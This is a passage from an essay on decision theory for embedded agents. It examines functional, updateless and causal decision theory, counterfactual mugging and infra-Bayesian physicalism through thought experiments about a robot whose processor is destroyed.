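Evidential decision theory also recommends cooperating, since cooperating is evidence that the twin will cooperate too. But it does not distinguish the link between twins from a mere correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function. If both also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and replacing one with a green calculator would leave the other pink. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between each calculator's answer and the function *subjunctive dependence*.

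This distinction gives a sensible answer for the robot at the fork, which always went left because going right would have been a sign of cosmic-ray damage. A cosmic-ray strike does not depend on what the robot's program returns, so a robot using functional decision theory would go right.

### A crushed robot and its copy

In the fourth accident, suppose both lamps start out dark. The table shows what follows from each output of the program.

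| | both processors work | the beam has crushed the robot's processor |
|---|---|---|
| program returns "press" | both lamps lit | only the copy's lamp lit |
| program returns "wait" | both lamps dark | both lamps dark |

After the accident, the algorithm's output still makes a difference, but only in the copy's room. If the agent is one particular robot, it has lost its options, and another agent has similar ones. If the agent is the algorithm, it has lost one of its two instances, somewhat like a person who has lost a hand.

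The second description helps the robot less than it seems to. If the robot's goal was to light the lamp in its own room, the copy cannot serve that goal, because no wire runs from the copy to that lamp. If the goal was to light whichever lamp is in front of it, the copy can serve a goal of the same kind, but it could have done so even if nobody had built the first robot.

The two machines also stop receiving the same inputs. Before the accident, they shared a history, so a single output determined what both would do. Afterwards the copy's history keeps growing and the robot's does not, so the copy chooses outputs for histories the robot never had. Lesser damage can also stop the copy's choice from determining what the robot does. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a cosmic ray might change one calculator's answer and not the other's. Similarly, a robot with a faulty processor may no longer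 reliably run its program.

Functional decision theory doesn't require us to say that the robot survives as its copy. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they refer to a shared logical object only to simplify the exposition, and could have said instead that the decision-makers depend on each other. They take no position on what computations ultimately are. The copy can therefore take into account every machine that runs its program without believing that it is the machine under the beam. Once the copy is the only instance left and nobody is predicting it, its best choice is the same under causal and functional decision theory.

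### A predictor that pays after the accident

A policy can matter to an agent that never has the chance to carry it out. In a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce this, but she can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares set the cost of being left to die at $1,000,000. If the driver is equally accurate with honest and dishonest travellers, the average losses are

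*would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990*

*would not pay: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000*

Causal and evidential decision theorists would both refuse to pay once they were safely in the city, so the driver, predicting this, usually leaves them in the desert. A traveller who dies there never gets to choose whether to pay, but the driver left her behind because she would have refused.

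We can vary *counterfactual mugging* so that the agent is already destroyed when its policy takes effect. Vladimir Nesov introduced the original puzzle in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. At noon, a predictor who never errs studies the robot's program. At five, a fair coin determines whether the beam falls.

- If the beam does not fall, the predictor asks the robot to hand over $100 of its owner's money and offers nothing in return.
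- If the beam falls, it crushes the processor, and no copy is running. At eight, the predictor works out whether the robot would have handed over the $100. If so, she pays the owner $10,000.

The robot knows these rules and wants its owner to have as much money as possible.

| policy | beam misses | beam crushes the robot | average |
|---|---|---|---|
| hand over $100 | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
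| refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the beam has fallen and destroyed the robot, and it is now eight o'clock. The robot has no option under causal decision theory, which ranks acts by their effects, because a destroyed robot cannot act. Its policy still matters under updateless decision theory, because the owner receives $10,000 if the program would have returned "hand over" and nothing otherwise.

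These verdicts are compatible because one concerns what the robot can do at eight and the other what the payment depends on. Theorists disagree about the intact robot, which knows that the beam missed. A causal theorist tells it to refuse, since the $100 would buy nothing, but an updateless theorist tells it to pay because its calculation still includes the history in which the beam fell.

The encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* says that in the original puzzle, causal and evidential agents refuse to pay when asked but would have agreed to beforehand. If our robot could rewrite its program at eleven, before the predictor studied it, even a causal theorist would tell it to become a robot that pays. Rewriting the program would be an ordinary act with a delayed effect, like setting the timer. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating such advice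 as a matter of "cooperating with your past self" and not as part of decision theory. That would explain why the intact robot might pay without implying that the crushed one has any options.

Critics deny that the intact robot should pay the $100. The review *On Functional Decision Theory* discusses a similar problem with two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000, and the other contains $1,000,000 only if a reliable predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. An agent who sees that both are full is certain to gain an extra $1,000 by taking both. The review calls this the rational choice, even though most people who would take both find the large box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows their theory, because its followers end up richer. A critic can accept this and still say that a useful disposition sometimes leads to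 irrational acts. Both sides are discussing what a working agent should do when it sees two full boxes or is asked for $100, so neither position implies that a wrecked robot has a choice.

### From dependence to control

To conclude that the destroyed robot still controls the payment at eight, we would need a stronger argument:

1. The payment depends on what the algorithm returns.
2. The agent is the algorithm.
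3. An agent controls whatever depends on what it returns.
4. Therefore, the agent controls the payment.

The predictor's method partly determines whether the payment depends on the algorithm. If she runs the program to see what it returns, she creates another instance of it, as in the case of the copy. She might instead prove from the code that the robot would pay, without running it. If she guesses from the colour of the robot's casing, the payment doesn't depend on the algorithm, even if her guess is right.

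Dependence on an algorithm is also hard to define. If the program returns "hand over" for a given input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. Asking what would have happened if it had returned "refuse" therefore means asking about something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such *counterpossible* reasoning the main drawback of their theory. They consider the problem technical, because mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be impossible for the conjecture to be false. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* concludes, less optimistically, that we cannot yet explain how functional agents could learn what they need to know, "even in principle", and that explaining it would take something like a formal theory of logical causality.

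Yudkowsky and Soares found that asking what would happen if the robot ran a different program doesn't avoid impossibilities. The predictor studied the program the robot actually has, so we would still have to imagine that program giving a different answer. The repaired agent in the five-and-ten problem had the same difficulty when something in its world responded to its real code.

If the agent is the algorithm, a falling beam can't destroy it, any more than it could destroy a policy. But an algorithm doesn't receive percepts or act at a particular time. A machine that computes the algorithm selects the actions, and a beam can crush that machine.

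The step from dependence to control is the weakest. The answers of two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, both depend on the rules of addition, but neither calculator controls the other. The robot and its copy are related just as symmetrically, so if the robot controls what the copy does, the copy also controls what the robot does. It may be better to say, as McCarthy and Hayes did of a deterministic machine, that the robot and its copy can each treat their own output as open until they have finished computing it. This supports attributing logical control to a twin who is still deciding, but not to a crushed processor.

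Cooperation between twins may not require logical control. *Anthropic Decision Theory* bases it on "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how an agent's decision is related to others' decisions and become true if the agents hold them. If each twin expects the other to choose as she does and acts on this expectation, both will cooperate, but this works only for agents that can still have beliefs.

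### Unrealised behaviour as part of the agent

Nesov proposes a broader conception of an embedded agent, as a collection of alternative behaviours for different possible situations rather than one specific computation. More of the robot would survive under this conception. A description that left out the unrealised behaviours would be incomplete, and "hand over $100 if the beam misses" would be as much a part of the robot as its arm. Nesov compares this to an organism in which each cell contains a blueprint of the whole body, since we can infer a great deal from an agent's actual design about what it would do in other situations.

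On this conception, the beam destroyed the robot's future in one history and left its behaviour in the other untouched. The predictor pays the owner because of that other behaviour, so Nesov's idea describes the case well. But calling the behaviour part of the agent does not make it available, because it belongs to a history in which the beam missed, and nobody in the history where it hit can choose it. Nesov thinks his idea adds essentially nothing new. The earlier definition of a policy already included entries for histories that never occur.

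### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

If an agent exists wherever its algorithm runs, we need to know when a physical world runs an algorithm. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which offers a mathematical answer. Kosoy explained it in the podcast interview *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022). Like other critics of AIXI, she objects that the AIXI framework leaves out the agent's destruction.

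She also points out that such agents draw odd conclusions from trivial events. If someone throws a towel over the camera, every pixel goes black. The agent takes seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever this happens, because "all pixels are black" is simple to describe in terms of percepts, even though a law that singled out one camera would be extremely complicated to describe in terms of physics.

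The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory concerns uncertainty. The agent works with a set of probability distributions and chooses the policy whose worst expected result is best, much as Wyeth and Hutter's agent did when it treated missing probability as ignorance. The "physicalist" part concerns what the hypotheses describe. Each one joins beliefs about two things:

- *Computational facts*, meaning what each program returns.
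- *Physical states*, meaning how the world is, described without reference to any agent's percepts or actions.

Since the hypothesis describes the world without taking any agent's point of view, it needs no separate bridge hypothesis. Kosoy's agent knows its own source code and searches the hypothetical world for places where that code runs. The agent would expect to perceive the inputs the code receives there. Kosoy told Filan that if the code doesn't run anywhere in a world, the agent can more or less ignore that world.

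The *bridge transform* determines which programs a physical world runs. The test is whether the state of the world depends on what the program returns. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* explains this with 7 × 9. If the state of the world is consistent only with the answer 63, the world has computed the product. If it is equally consistent with 16 and 42, nothing in the world depends on the answer. In that case, nobody has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out mentally or arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

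The test also works with probabilities. Suppose the robot's program can return "press" or "wait", and our physical description includes only the lamp.

| | lamp lit | lamp dark |
|---|---|---|
| if the program returns "press" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| if the program returns "wait" | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| overlap (the smaller number in each column) | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The overlap adds up to 0.3, which is the share of cases in which the lamp might behave the same way whatever the program returns. The probability that the world is not running the program is therefore at most 0.3. If the two rows were identical, the overlap would be 1, and the lamp's behavior would be no evidence that the program was running.

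Cutting the wire would make the two rows identical, although the processor would still work. A description that included the processor would show that the program is still running, so the robot is still present after it loses the wire or the arm. If the beam crushes the processor, the program stops running in that room, but it still runs next door if the copy is there.

The predictor is a harder case. If she pays exactly when the robot would have handed over the $100, the owner's bank balance depends on what the program returns. Under the test, the world has therefore run that computation, even if she found the answer by a short proof. This sense of "run" is so broad that a note in her file reading "would pay" may satisfy it. The note doesn't weigh options or respond to anything, so it would be odd to call it an agent.

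Kosoy and Appel's theory attributes a choice to the agent only if the world has also run the agent's earlier choices in the same history. This excludes copies started up with false memories, for which an updateless agent would also take responsibility. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the theory's formal guarantees require assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory, so they would not cover a robot whose records a magnet had erased.

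### The monotonicity principle

The original bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it is not, because a closer look at the world might always reveal some small process that depends on the program. The theory therefore cannot rule out that the robot's program is still running somewhere after the beam falls.

This leads to the *monotonicity principle*, under which running more computations in the universe can never make an outcome worse. Suppose a selfish robot can have only two experiences, seeing a lit room and seeing a dark one. Under the principle, it must rank having both experiences at least as high as having either one, and having either one at least as high as having neither, even if its designers wanted it to hate the dark. No outcome can be worse for this robot than death, and an extra copy of it can never make things worse. In Martin and colleagues'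 model, by contrast, negative rewards made death the best outcome.

Most people think some lives are so bad that it would be better not to create them. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* shows how the theory conflicts with this view. An agent can give a child an ice cream, but only by creating a person who will be tortured for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, so it assumes that countless copies of this torture are already happening, perhaps inside quarks. It doesn't assume that the unobserved world is full of ice cream, because that would be good. If another copy of the same experience adds little or no harm, the agent will therefore create the victim so that the child gets the ice cream.

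According to a reply to the post, this conclusion follows only if the agent allows that anything at all might be running somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism makes this assumption because it makes the mathematics convenient when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world, but nobody yet knows whether it is necessary. The argument also fails without the idea that copies add little to the total, but the theory relies heavily on that idea.

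*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* replaces the bridge transform with a "conservative" version. Roughly, this version assumes that a program is not running unless the hypothesis gives some reason to think that it is. A hypothesis can then include the claim that the robot's program has stopped, although the agent still cannot learn this with confidence. The agent can also rank some experiences as worse than having none. A drawback is that making a hypothesis more precise can now add possibilities about which programs are running, when one would expect it only to remove them. The theory still lacks an account of how a physicalist agent would learn.

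### An algorithm that nothing depends on

While a copy or a predictor remains, a causal theorist has to accept that what happens may still depend on what the destroyed robot's program returns, even though the robot no longer does anything. But suppose the beam crushes the only processor running the program, a fire destroys every record of the code, and nobody has predicted or ever will predict its output. The program, considered as a mathematical function, still has a value for every input, just as 7 × 9 is 63 on a planet where nobody multiplies. But even if we could suppose that value to be different, nothing in the world would be different as a result.

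People who identify agents with algorithms also have to accept that an agent can lose its options in a particular world. Dai's algorithm can safely ignore any program that neither calls it with its present input nor depends on its output, and Kosoy's agent can ignore a world in which its code does not run. Dai does mention that the algorithm would always have something to influence if every mathematical structure exists, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed, because some of those structures would contain the robot's program. But the program's output in those structures would not affect the lamp in this room.
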